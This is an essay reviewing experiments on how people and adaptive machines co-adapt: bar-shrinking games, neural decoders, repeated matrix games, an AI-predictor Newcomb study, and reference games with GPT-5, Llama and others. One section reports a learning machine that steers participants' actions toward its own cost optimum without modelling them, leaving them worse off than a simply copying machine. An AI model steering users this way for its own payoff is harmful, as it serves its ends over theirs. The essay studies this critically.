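In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) asked people to make a bar on a screen as small as possible by moving a cursor from side to side. The bar's height also depended on a number that a machine chose and participants couldn't see. The machine learned in a different way in each of three experiments, which had 20 participants each. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint. *Scientific Reports* published a later version in August 2025.

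Let *h* be the cursor's position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and let *m* be the machine's number. Each player has a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better:

person: ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

machine: ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

The players' interests overlap only partly. The person's cost is zero when *h* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.7, while the machine's cost is zero when *h* and *m* are both 0.

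To find the Nash equilibrium, we hold *m* fixed and find the *h* that minimizes the person's cost. The slope of her cost is *h* − *m*/3 + 2/15, which is zero when *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. The same step for the machine gives *m* = *h*. Both equations hold only when *h* and *m* are both −0.2.

In the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the person chooses *h* knowing that the machine will respond with *m* = *h*. Replacing *m* with *h* in her cost gives

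(2/5)*h*² − (4/25)*h* + 12/125,

which is lowest when *h* is 0.2. The next table includes these two outcomes and three others. The costs follow from the two formulas.

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
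| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### A slow machine and a fast one

In the first experiment, the machine moved its number a fraction α, the adaptation rate, of the way towards the cursor's position 60 times a second. This always lowered the machine's own cost. Each participant played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven rates between 0 and 1. The program swapped left and right at random between trials so that people couldn't memorise a good position.

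Participants ended up close to the Nash equilibrium when α was 0 and close to the Stackelberg equilibrium when α was 1. At each extreme, their average position differed clearly from the other equilibrium but not detectably from the predicted one. A faster machine therefore improved people's outcomes without worsening its own.

This happens because people judge a move by how the bar changes. Suppose someone tries each new position for half a second before deciding whether it is an improvement. If the machine is slow, it has hardly reacted by then, so she treats *m* as fixed. If the machine is fast, the bar already reflects its reaction, so she learns what happens when it follows her.

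| Adaptation rate α | Share of the machine's reaction she sees | Where she settles (*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.20 |
| 0.003 | 9% | −0.16 |
| 0.01 | 26% | −0.08 |
| 0.03 | 60% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.20 |

The half-second is an assumption, and the table is an illustration, not data. But Chasnov and colleagues simulated the same idea, with a person who tests small moves more slowly than the machine updates. They also note that if people had followed the slope of their own cost with *m* held fixed, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where play settled.

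The two extreme conditions are less demanding tests than they sound. At a rate of 0, the program kept *m* at the machine's Nash value of −0.2. At a rate of 1, the machine copied the cursor instantly. In both cases, participants only had to find the lowest point of a fixed curve, which required no beliefs about a partner. They also received a flat $2 however small they made the bar, so their "payoff" was an instruction to make it small, which they seem to have followed.

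The game has only one Nash equilibrium, so it can't show how a pair settles on one of several conventions, as pairs do in the A/B game. It does support part of the earlier argument about leading a change, that a person gains more from moving first when the machine follows quickly.

### A display that hides the machine's reaction

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the result depends on what people can see. It used similar games, but one or both players controlled two numbers instead of one. Each version had 30 participants. When participants saw only their current cost, shown as the size of a circle, the earlier pattern appeared again. Their typical position was near the Nash equilibrium at an adaptation rate of 0.001, near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1, and about halfway between the two at 0.01.

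Another group saw a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, with lighter dots marking lower-cost positions. This gave them more information, but their positions were closer to the Nash equilibrium than the first group's. At the middle rate, their costs were also higher.

The likely reason is that the grid showed the cost of each position if the AI's current action stayed the same. In the bar game, a person at the Stackelberg equilibrium has a cost of 0.080. A grid like this would show her a cost of 0.044 if she moved left to −0.067. Once the AI had responded to her move, her actual cost would be 0.108. If she kept following the grid, she would end up at the Nash equilibrium with a cost of 0.144.

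Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when the AI was slow, but paid more attention to the colour under the cursor when it was fast because the map's predictions kept failing. They didn't track where people looked, so this is a guess. The two displays also differed in both the amount of information and the judgement required, with one group judging size and the other shading. Still, a preview that ignores how an assistant will react could mislead its users in the same way.

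### An accurate model can leave the machine worse off

In the second experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine's policy was a straight line, *m* = *Lh* plus a constant. The machine changed the slope *L* between trials, starting at 1. It ran trials in pairs, adding a small constant to its number in the second trial of each pair. It then divided the change in the person's position by the change in its own number to estimate the person's reaction, *s*.

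At the start, theory predicts that *s* is −0.2, so if the machine's number rises by 0.1, the person moves left by 0.02. The machine then chooses the best slope against someone who reacts this way:

*L* = (1 − 2*s*)/(1 − *s*),

which is about 1.17. The person adapts to the new slope, the machine measures her reaction again, and so on. In theory, *L* approaches 1.35 and *s* approaches −0.54. At that point each side's expectation about the other's reactions is correct, and neither has a reason to change its policy. Game theorists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

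After ten rounds, the slopes were close to these values. People's positions had moved away from the Stackelberg equilibrium but stopped somewhat short of the predicted point.

The machine predicted people's reactions fairly accurately, but acting on those predictions made it do worse. At its first update, the machine's model predicts that its cost will fall from 0.0200 to about 0.0195. That would be true if the person kept reacting as before, but she adapts to the new slope, and the machine's cost rises to about 0.0305. By the end it should be about 0.043, more than twice its starting value, while the person's cost has fallen by a quarter. The machine had an up-to-date model of her policy but didn't allow for how changing its own policy would change hers.

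### Steering people without knowing what they want

In the third experiment, the machine had no model of the person. It played two trials with slightly different slopes, compared its own costs, and changed *L* in whichever direction had lowered them. This experiment also had ten pairs of trials.

This method can find a slope at which the person's best response produces the machine's ideal outcome. Suppose the cursor is at 0 and the machine plays *m* = *Lh*. If the person moves slightly to the right, her own movement raises her cost by 2/15 per unit of *h*. But *m* also rises by *L* per unit of *h*, which lowers her cost by 22*L*/75. The two effects cancel when *L* is 5/11, or about 0.45. At that slope her best response is to stay at 0, so *m* is also 0, which is the machine's ideal outcome.

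The machine moved people towards a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a policy for responding to the other player instead of choosing an action first. It did this without estimating people's costs. Chasnov and colleagues describe the machine as "effectively controlling" people's actions, even though the people responded optimally throughout.

People were worse off than with a machine that simply copied them, but better off than at the Nash equilibrium. Their cost is 0.096 at the machine's optimum, compared with 0.080 at the Stackelberg equilibrium and 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. Whether the machine harmed them therefore depends on which alternative we compare it with, a problem that also came up with the do-nothing baseline.

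The evidence that people reached the machine's optimum is weaker than the evidence that they moved towards it. Their final positions didn't differ significantly from the optimum, but on average they were about 0.7 standard deviations away from it, and the slope was still significantly above 5/11. The published test statistics imply only nine or ten observations rather than the stated 20, and a test with so few can easily miss a real difference.

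The preprint reports several variations that support the main finding. Play also moved to the machine's optimum when *L* started at 0 instead of 1, and when the researchers placed the optimum at other points on a small grid. All three experiments gave similar results with cost functions of a different mathematical form.

The third machine changed people's behaviour but can't have changed their preferences, because the researchers had fixed these in the instructions. It therefore had no influence incentive in the earlier sense. It changed which action was best for people who still wanted the same thing. Someone who watched only the cursor might think the participants had come to like the middle of the screen.

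### Neural interfaces with two learners

A person learning to use a prosthesis faces a problem similar to the bar-shrinking task. A neural interface measures biological signals, such as muscle or brain activity, and a program called a decoder turns them into commands for a device such as a prosthesis. The user learns which signals produce the movement she wants, while the decoder learns which movements her signals indicate. If both learn at once, each has to adapt to something the other keeps changing.

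In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), participants made a cursor follow a moving target using muscle signals, which an adaptive decoder translated into cursor movements. Their tracking improved during the experiment. The decoder's starting settings didn't affect performance, but its learning rate did, and some learning rates disrupted co-adaptation. Varying how heavily the decoder's objective penalised its own "effort" changed how much effort users made, but not how well they tracked the target.

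Measuring only tracking accuracy would therefore have missed part of the adaptation. Two users might follow a target equally well even if one works her muscles much harder, and that difference could matter a lot over a day of using a prosthetic arm.

*A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* describes co-adaptation as a process in which the signals carry more and more information about the user's intention until they reach the limit of what the device can measure. The claim that this information doesn't decrease applies only "under effective learning conditions", and Madduri's results suggest that a poor choice of learning rate can prevent them.

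Some assisting machines estimate what a person is trying to minimise. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports an experiment in which 20 people alternated between two-minute trials with a robot's help and one-minute trials without it. The robot updated this estimate as each person moved, and for one representative participant the estimate settled in about 20 seconds, which is fast enough to be useful within a session. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give, and the person's behaviour may already reflect the robot's help.

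### Repeated games in which cooperation pays

The bar game gives participants a continuous choice and almost no information about the other player. Most older experiments use matrix games, in which each player picks from a few actions and a table gives the payoffs. When the same players repeat such a game, the repeated game often has many equilibria, because each player can base later choices on what the other did earlier.

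Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma into a movement task. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pairs of people mostly reached the Nash equilibrium, in which both defect. People who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution. Pairs presumably had difficulty cooperating because the two players had separate goals, not because they couldn't make the movements.

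*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) compared people with learning algorithms in four matrix games. The 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played at least 50 rounds of each game without knowing whether the other player was a person or a program. They earned between $5 and $15 depending on their scores.

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, with 0.6 points each for mutual cooperation and 0.2 each for mutual defection. In another, Shapley's game, at most one player scores in any round. Two players who choose at random average a third of a point each, but if they adopt the simple convention of taking turns winning, they average half a point.

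Slow learning was a serious obstacle for earlier algorithms. When the researchers had eight of them play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, five were still earning roughly what random play would, even well after 100 rounds. Two others learned quickly but settled on defection. Only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. It chooses among ready-made strategies, some that lead and some that follow, and drops those that don't meet its current target for earnings.

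The learning algorithm S++ did about as well with people as people did with each other. Two copies of S++ earned more on average than two people, who often failed to find a compromise that would have helped them both. The exception was Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. S++ began by trying to force its partner to give way, and two copies sometimes took more than 50 rounds to stop. An older learning method did worse overall than both people and S++.

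A later algorithm combined learning with signalling, and in a variety of repeated games it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the 2014 algorithms had to learn about each partner from moves alone. A current language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can propose taking turns, but we can't infer from S++ how well it would keep to the agreement.

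People may also try to teach a partner that learns. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* describes an experiment in which people played a stag hunt on a board with simulated agents. Some agents learned from the results, while others always hunted stag, always hunted hare, moved at random or followed another fixed rule. People took longer over their moves with the learning agents. In games where they got no payoff, they also took longer routes across the board, and the researchers thought they might have been trying to guide the agents towards the stag.

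If so, these players accepted a short-term loss to lead their partner to a better equilibrium, like the person who switches to B and waits. But they may also have taken longer routes because they were unsure what the agent would do, and the researchers present the teaching explanation only as a possibility.

Averages can also hide large differences between players. In *Belief over reward in human and AI competition*, people who were better at forming beliefs about their opponent's beliefs performed better and stayed closer to the game-theoretic predictions, especially in roles that gave them more influence over the opponent. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) found that people's ability to respond optimally depends heavily on how complicated the payoff table is. Its participants received no feedback, while those in the bar game could see the result of every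 small movement, so the near-optimal play in the bar game may not carry over to choices whose results are slow or hard to see.

### An AI that always predicts the same choice

People's beliefs about a machine may change their choices even when the payoffs are fixed. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will open only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will open both. The prediction is final before she chooses, so opening both boxes always earns her $1 more than opening only Box B.

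In two one-round studies, the researchers told some participants that an AI had made a prediction and others that a random device had decided what was in Box B. In the first study, 41 per cent of the AI group gave up the certain dollar, compared with 26 per cent of the random group. In the second, 42 to 45 per cent of the AI group gave it up, compared with about 15 per cent of the random group. The "AI" didn't predict anything. The payoffs were the same in both groups, so the difference must have come from how people thought about the source of the prediction. People who believe the AI can foresee their choice may treat opening only Box B as a sign that the money is there.

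In a further study, 201 participants faced the choice in each of five rounds. For half of them, the AI always predicted they would open only Box B, and for the others it always predicted they would open both. After each round, participants saw the prediction and their earnings.

| The AI's fixed prediction | Earnings from opening only Box B | Earnings from opening both |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $4 |
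| Both boxes | $0 | $1 |

When the AI always predicted "only Box B", the share of people opening only that box stayed about the same. When it always predicted "both", the share fell to 30.6 per cent by the last round. Across the two groups, the share of correct predictions therefore rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent. This rise came entirely from changes in the users' choices, although the accuracy figures alone might suggest that the AI was learning about them.

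Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payoffs in the table may explain it more simply. When the AI always predicted "both", people who opened only Box B found it empty and earned nothing. They could learn from that experience alone to take the certain dollar, even if they didn't care what the AI expected. In the other group, opening only Box B earned $3 every time, so people had less reason to change. The prediction determined both what people read and what they were paid, and the study can't separate the two effects. To separate them, researchers could fill the boxes in the same fixed way for another group but tell that group that a random device determined the contents.

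Without such a group, it is also hard to interpret the 30.6 per cent who still opened only Box B in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare them with the 15.3 per cent who did so in the earlier study's random group, and conclude that the AI's influence survived repeated failures. But people in the random group chose only once, so they had no earlier rounds to learn from. The comparison is suggestive, but the one-round studies give better evidence that belief in an AI's foresight affects what people do.

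### Changing the payoffs partway through

In all of these games, the players' goals stayed fixed during play. Researchers could easily change a player's goal partway through, and the bar game would give exact predictions. Suppose the third machine has learned the slope 5/11, and the researchers then reverse the sign of the (2/15)*h* term in the person's cost, so that she has a reason to move right instead of left. Her best response jumps from 0 to about 0.34, and the machine's cost rises from 0 to about 0.07.

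The machine would then start adjusting *L* again. In theory it would arrive at −5/11, where the person's best response is again 0, even though her preferences have changed. The machine would never need to detect this change, because it responds only to its own costs.

An experiment like this would show how quickly people and machines recover from a preference shift that someone else imposes at a known time. It would not show how preferences change by themselves, or whether an AI can change them. The shift would also be fairly easy for the person to notice. Her cost at 0 is 0.096 both before and after the switch, so the bar wouldn't change at first, but it would start to shrink as soon as she moved to the right. Someone who has gradually started to want commentary with her Friday table gets no such feedback.

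## Experiments on shared language between people and language models

When a user types "the short one", the name works only if the assistant connects it with the right table. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how pairs settle on such names. Their main tool is the reference game, in which, over many rounds, one partner describes an item and the other picks it out. The goal stays the same throughout, as in the bar game, so a change in wording is unlikely to reflect a preference shift.

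### How pairs of people shorten their descriptions

The items usually have no everyday name. Many experiments use tangrams, figures that are made of simple geometric shapes and can look a bit like a dancer or a kneeling man. One partner, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. They see the figures in different orders, so the director can't just say "the third one".

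Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs ran the classic version of this task in 1986. The director proposes a description, and the matcher accepts it, questions it or suggests something else. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) recount in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that pairs needed fewer words and fewer turns as the rounds went on. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of baskets in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. One of their human pairs tried several descriptions of a basket in the first two rounds and had settled on "scary rodent" by the third, with the matcher supplying some of the words.

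Susan Brennan and Clark (1996) called this kind of agreement a conceptual pact. Partners who call a figure "the ice skater" have agreed, for now, to see it as a skater. A pact belongs to the pair, so a new partner may not understand it. Pairs also sometimes keep an agreed description when a more efficient one is available, much as the A/B pair kept playing A.

An invented example shows why descriptions start long and become short. Suppose the director scores 1 point for a correct pick and loses 0.01 points for each word. At first, a 20-word description works 80 per cent of the time and a 6-word one 50 per cent. The long one scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 on average and the short one 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44, so the director uses the long one. After a few rounds the matcher knows what the director has in mind, and the two descriptions work 95 and 93 per cent of the time. The long one now scores 0.75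 and the short one 0.87, so the director switches to the short one. A director who lost no points for words would keep using the long one, and language models behave much like that director.

Not everyone shortens their descriptions. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) collected 200 games in which people described everyday objects without naming them. In 35.5 per cent of the games, the speaker kept changing the description. The researchers thought these speakers had misread the instructions and left them out of the human benchmark. They may be right, but the human curve in their charts therefore shows people who form conventions rather than people in general.

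### Modelling the partner or repeating what worked

Psychologists disagree about what mental processes people need to form these conventions. On one account, the director keeps track of what the matcher knows, including what the matcher knows about the director, and chooses words accordingly. This is close to Lewis's requirement of common knowledge. Other researchers think much simpler processes are enough. People might repeat the words they have heard most often, or recently heard words might come to mind more easily (priming).

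Both accounts predict that descriptions will stabilise, so the human results alone can't easily distinguish between them. Language models offer a new test because they are very good at continuing patterns in the text they are given, but researchers disagree about whether they represent what a partner knows.

A name that works for one pair can also spread. Robert Hawkins and colleagues proposed an explanation in *From Partners to Populations* (2023). In their model, a speaker has general expectations about what people mean by a word and particular expectations for each partner. With a stranger, the speaker starts from the general ones. When one partner understands "the skater", the speaker mostly updates their expectations of that partner. But if five partners in a row understand it, the speaker infers that people in general probably do, and will try it on the next stranger.

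This reasoning resembles that of Shih and colleagues, who compare many partners to separate what a task requires from each partner's conventions. An assistant that keeps separate notes on each user and never compares them can't generalize from individual partners to the group.

### GPT-5 with people and with itself

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of pair: two people, a person with GPT-5, and two copies of GPT-5. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams, in five blocks that each used every figure once. The partners swapped roles after each round. The director sent one message, the matcher chose a figure, and both saw whether the choice was right. The researchers recruited 168 students and kept the 109 who finished. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person, and they gave GPT-5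 the same instructions as people, plus some notes on format.

| Pair | Accuracy in the first block | Accuracy by the end | Words per message at first | Words per message by the end | Words per correct pick by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 | 57 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Between the other two | About 30 | 43 |

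The last column is message length divided by accuracy. All three kinds of pair improved, but mixed pairs were still less accurate in the last block than human pairs were in the first.

The two copies of GPT-5 must have used the history of the game, because they got nearly half of the first block wrong but reached 86 per cent accuracy in the second block and 99 per cent by the fourth. If thinking alike had been enough, they would have done well from the start. However, they didn't use the history to shorten their messages. Unlike people, who have to type and read, GPT-5 had no reason to prefer short messages unless someone gave it one.

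Jones and colleagues also measured how far each description reused words from the previous description of the same figure. Their score divides the number of words that appear in both descriptions by the number that appear in either. By the last block, it was 0.43 for human pairs, 0.30 for mixed pairs and about twice the human score for AI pairs. However, the score penalises shortening. A director who cuts a description from 20 words to 6 can score at most 0.3, even if all six words are old. The AI pairs' lead therefore comes partly from their long messages.

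People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. About 68 per cent of the descriptions in human pairs were analogies such as "the ice skater", compared with 5 per cent in AI pairs. AI pairs mostly listed shapes and angles or combined such a list with an analogy. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't take up. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other.

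In most combinations of partners, a director reused more words when the last description had worked. GPT-5 did this reliably when directing another copy of itself, but not when directing a person.

### A prompt to write like a person

The mixed pairs might have failed only because GPT-5's style was awkward, so Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment with 142 participants. They prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. They had adjusted this prompt in trial games between AI systems until the descriptions looked human.

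The new prompt made messages in the mixed pairs similar in style to those between people. They were about as short, and a similar share were analogies. GPT-5 also began to reuse more words after a success. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt, but mixed pairs remained clearly less accurate than human pairs and reused fewer words. This comparison of word reuse is fairer than the one in the first experiment because the messages were now of similar length.

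Wordiness therefore can't be the whole explanation. People's attitude to machines can't be either, since 59 per cent of those who played with the newly prompted GPT-5 thought it was human, about what guessing would produce. An inability to form conventions can't explain the result either, because two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt used short messages and were still highly accurate. This last finding is weaker evidence than the others, though, because the researchers developed the prompt on such pairs.

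The results also count against a simple version of the idea that forming conventions depends mainly on modelling a partner's mind. If it did, and if people are better at such modelling than language models, pairs with one person should do better than pairs with none, but they did worse. But as Jones and colleagues point out, two copies of GPT-5 may succeed together either because the model has some capacity to reason about a partner or because forming conventions doesn't require that capacity.

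The paper suggests that partners need to start with similar ways of interpreting what they see. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same training and were given the same prompt, so if one sees a figure as a leaping dancer, the other probably can too. A person may see something else, and then "leaping dancer" won't help them identify the figure, however short the label is.

This is plausible, but it covers at least two problems. GPT-5 may have its own reasonable way of seeing the figures, or it may see them badly. If it mistakes an arm for a leg, another copy will probably make the same mistake and still choose the right figure, while a person will be confused by the description. Better vision would solve the second problem but not necessarily the first. Pairing different AI models would help test how much the shared training matters, and the basket experiment includes a few such pairs.

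### Why AI pairs failed with the baskets

Zeng and colleagues gave the director 12 baskets in a particular order, and the matcher had to recreate that order from a set that included extra baskets. Partners kept the same roles for all four rounds and could chat freely, so the matcher could ask questions before choosing. The study had 89 pairs, and every AI partner was GPT-5.2.

Human pairs' accuracy again improved, from 80 per cent to over 90, and they used fewer words over time. But this time the AI pairs' accuracy fell, from 92 per cent in the first round to 77 per cent in the fourth. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and didn't cut down later. AI matchers tended to repeat the director's whole description, whereas people wrote "got it".

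In mixed pairs, the roles mattered a lot. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at about 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy was the lowest of any group in the first round and didn't improve. These pairs also used the most words. Since partners could ask questions here, the mixed pairs' trouble with the tangrams can't be due only to the ban on conversation.

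Part of the decline had little to do with language. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a matcher who understood every description would still have misplaced some. But when it directed people, GPT-5.2 also kept introducing new words for baskets it had already described, which is a failure to keep a convention.

AI pairs had reached 99 per cent in one experiment and declined in the other. Fixed roles are an obvious possible explanation, since a partner who always directs never has to use the other's descriptions. Researchers from both teams investigated this in a follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). LVLMs are large vision-language models, which handle both images and text. The researchers kept the baskets and the fixed roles and ran 40 games between copies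 of the same model, half with GPT-5.2 and half with GPT-5.5. Half the games used a general instruction to be "concise but informative". The rest used a much blunter prompt, with an instruction for the director to use one or two words in later rounds and a claim that every character kept the partner waiting.

| Model | Words per round with the general instruction | Words per round with the blunt prompt |
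|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | About 465 |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | About 173 |

With the blunt prompt, GPT-5.5 cut its descriptions from about five words per basket to under three, reused all of its earlier wording by the last round, and was 97.5 per cent accurate. With the general instruction, both models shortened their descriptions only modestly. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the prompts explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

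The follow-up supports this conclusion for message length, but the earlier studies had hardly differed on that. GPT-5 with its default instructions had also kept writing messages of more than 50 words. The earlier studies differed mainly in accuracy. In the follow-up, accuracy was high under both prompts, so neither fixed roles nor the general instruction can explain the earlier decline.

A likelier cause is whether the AI could look back at earlier pictures. In the original basket experiment, it saw each round's pictures once and kept only the text of earlier rounds. In the follow-up, as in the tangram experiment, it also had the earlier pictures, so it could check which basket an old description referred to. The reasoning setting may also have mattered, since GPT-5.2 played the original games with it at "none". In a few extra games at higher settings, AI pairs were 92 to 100 per cent accurate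 in the last round. The researchers ran at most two games per setting and didn't vary access to the pictures separately, so neither explanation is established.

The same small set of extra games included pairs of different models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50 per cent accuracy whichever model directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8 per cent when GPT-5.2 directed and 63 per cent when Claude did. These results fit the suggestion that partners need a similar starting point, though again there were at most two games of each kind.

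The follow-up also doesn't show that the instruction to be brief made the difference, because the two prompts differed in their output format and rules of conversation too. It involved no people. GPT-5.5 was the latest model available to the researchers, but the newest model that played with people in these experiments was GPT-5.2.

### Training models to form conventions

Training might produce the behaviour more generally than prompting, which has to spell it out for each task. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, using games between a speaker model and a listener model. At each turn the speaker produced four candidate descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed from each one. Training then favoured the shortest description that led to a correct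 guess over every candidate that was longer or failed.

Suppose the candidate descriptions have 12, 7, 4 and 2 words, and the listener guesses right from all but the 2-word one. Training then makes the 4-word description more likely than each of the other three, because it is the shortest that works. Very short descriptions usually fail early in a game, but later the listener can often work them out from the history. The speaker therefore learns to shorten its descriptions as the history grows, for the same reason as the director in the arithmetic above, even though the training rule doesn't require each description to be shorter than the last.

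People then played as listeners, choosing among four images. Over the course of a game with photographs, the trained model's messages became 41 per cent shorter while listeners' success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. Listeners also responded faster to the trained model than to models that hadn't learned to be brief.

The rule had to reward both success and brevity. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, messages were accurate but grew 7 per cent longer during the game. When they rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy fell almost to chance. Similarly, an assistant trained only to save its user's time might leave out something important.

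These are the best results so far for a model that forms conventions with people, and they give reason for less pessimism than the tangram experiment alone. But the task was easier. Listeners chose from four images instead of ten, and the model was always the speaker, so it never had to understand a name that a person had made up. The researchers had also used descriptions written by people to adapt the model's vision for the tangram games, which may have given it some of the common starting point that GPT-5 lacked.

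Hua and colleagues instead trained models on human conversation. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention more than once, and trained models to prefer the shorter wording for later mentions. A model trained only on these examples might be too brief from the start, so they added others in which the fuller wording was right because the thing was new. The model also learned to produce a special marker before a repeated mention, which helped it tell repeated mentions from first ones.

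The researchers tested the trained models on the game with everyday objects, which differs from the television dialogue used in training. Unmodified models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not become more efficient, and their messages often got longer. After training, a Gemma 2 model shortened its messages by 26 per cent over six repetitions and a Llama 3.1 model by 14 per cent, with almost no loss on a test of general ability. The trained Gemma model still ended at 31 characters a message, compared with 17 for the people in the benchmark.

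These tests used GPT-4o-mini as the listener instead of a person. In a pilot study, it performed about as well as human listeners, so it is a reasonable substitute for measuring accuracy. But tests without human listeners can't show whether people would find the short messages natural or start using them too.

### When people adopt the model's words

People can adapt to a model that doesn't adapt to them. Poelitz and colleagues asked 40 people to solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. A helper, who could see a target pattern of four pieces, told a worker which of 24 pieces to place and where. Half the participants were helpers and half were workers. In half the games the helper could also see the worker's progress. The same four pieces came up in four puzzles, so pairs had a reason to agree on names for them.

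People and GPT-4.1 mostly didn't develop a shared language while solving puzzles together. The stock of phrases that both partners used was small and shrank over time, and pairs didn't get better at the puzzles. GPT-4.1 kept referring to "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough. It also didn't retain corrections. One participant told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat this when the same piece came up in the next puzzle.

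But some people picked up a convention from the model. GPT-4.1 had to use a piece's identification number to move it, and it sometimes mentioned the number in its messages, though participants couldn't see the numbers themselves. People then began to write instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". A number is shorter than a description and identifies the piece unambiguously. However, people had to remember the numbers or ask for a list, and they had no less to read because the model kept giving full descriptions along with the numbers.

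This is the clearest case in these experiments of people adopting a model's terms, and it is easy to explain as a best response, since GPT-4.1 wasn't going to switch to the person's names. The pair settled on a convention because the person switched to the model's numbers, though another convention may have suited the person better. However, the increase in the use of numbers over the puzzles was not statistically significant, and the numbers entered the conversation because of how the researchers had connected the model to the puzzle.

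People can also respond to a model by adapting less. *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which two players each write a word at the same time, turn after turn, and try to reach the same word without repeating any. In one game, a person began with "sunshine" and GPT-4o with "cellar", and six turns later both wrote "door". Twenty people played 16 games each. The researchers varied whether the partner was a person or GPT-4o, and also which of the two participants were told they were playing with.

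People took longer to converge with GPT-4o than with another person, with games lasting an average of 8.4 rounds rather than 6.4. The share of games that ended in a match didn't differ significantly. Players also chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o. What they had been told about the partner made no detectable difference, so they seem to have been reacting to how the partner played.

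Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moved towards the person's last word more than another person would, and that people noticed this and stayed close to their own last word. Staying there would be sensible, because two players who copy each other only swap choices, as in the A/B game.

The evidence for this is indirect, because participants didn't report different strategies for the two kinds of partner. The researchers measured relatedness with a database of links between concepts, and the measure would also be low if GPT-4o chose words with fewer links. They accept that differences in vocabulary may explain part of the slower convergence.

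In the last of these experiments, the model seems to have done more of the adapting. Kouwenhoven (2025), in *Collaborative meaning-making*, had people learn an artificial language with words such as "watopo" for coloured shapes, then use it in a reference game. Players had to find the right picture among four, and could change the words during the game. Fifteen pairs were two people, and another 15 people played with Llama 3 70B but were told their partner was human.

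Human pairs improved from 52 per cent to 80 per cent over four rounds. Pairs of one person and one Llama model reached 66 per cent, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Pairs of Llama models produced longer words and often used one word for several pictures. The languages that people and Llama made together had shorter and more varied words and were closer to the human languages than to Llama's.

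Llama could adapt easily here because the researchers kept adding the latest words to its prompt. The language was also new to both sides, so neither had established habits in it, whereas GPT-5 began the tangram task with a strong habit of listing shapes. The overall comparison of languages doesn't show how much each partner adapted, which would require tracking each one's words from round to round. The experiment took about 70 minutes, too short to show whether people would carry a model's habits into conversations with others, as some researchers suspect has happened with chatbot vocabulary in public speech.

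## Experiments on joint action: games, robots and group norms

When two people carry a table through a door, one of them has to walk backwards. They may discuss who, but often one starts to turn the table and the other goes along. Psychologists call this kind of shared physical work joint action. In most experiments on it, partners can't talk, so each has to infer the other's plan from their movements.

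### When a robot should insist

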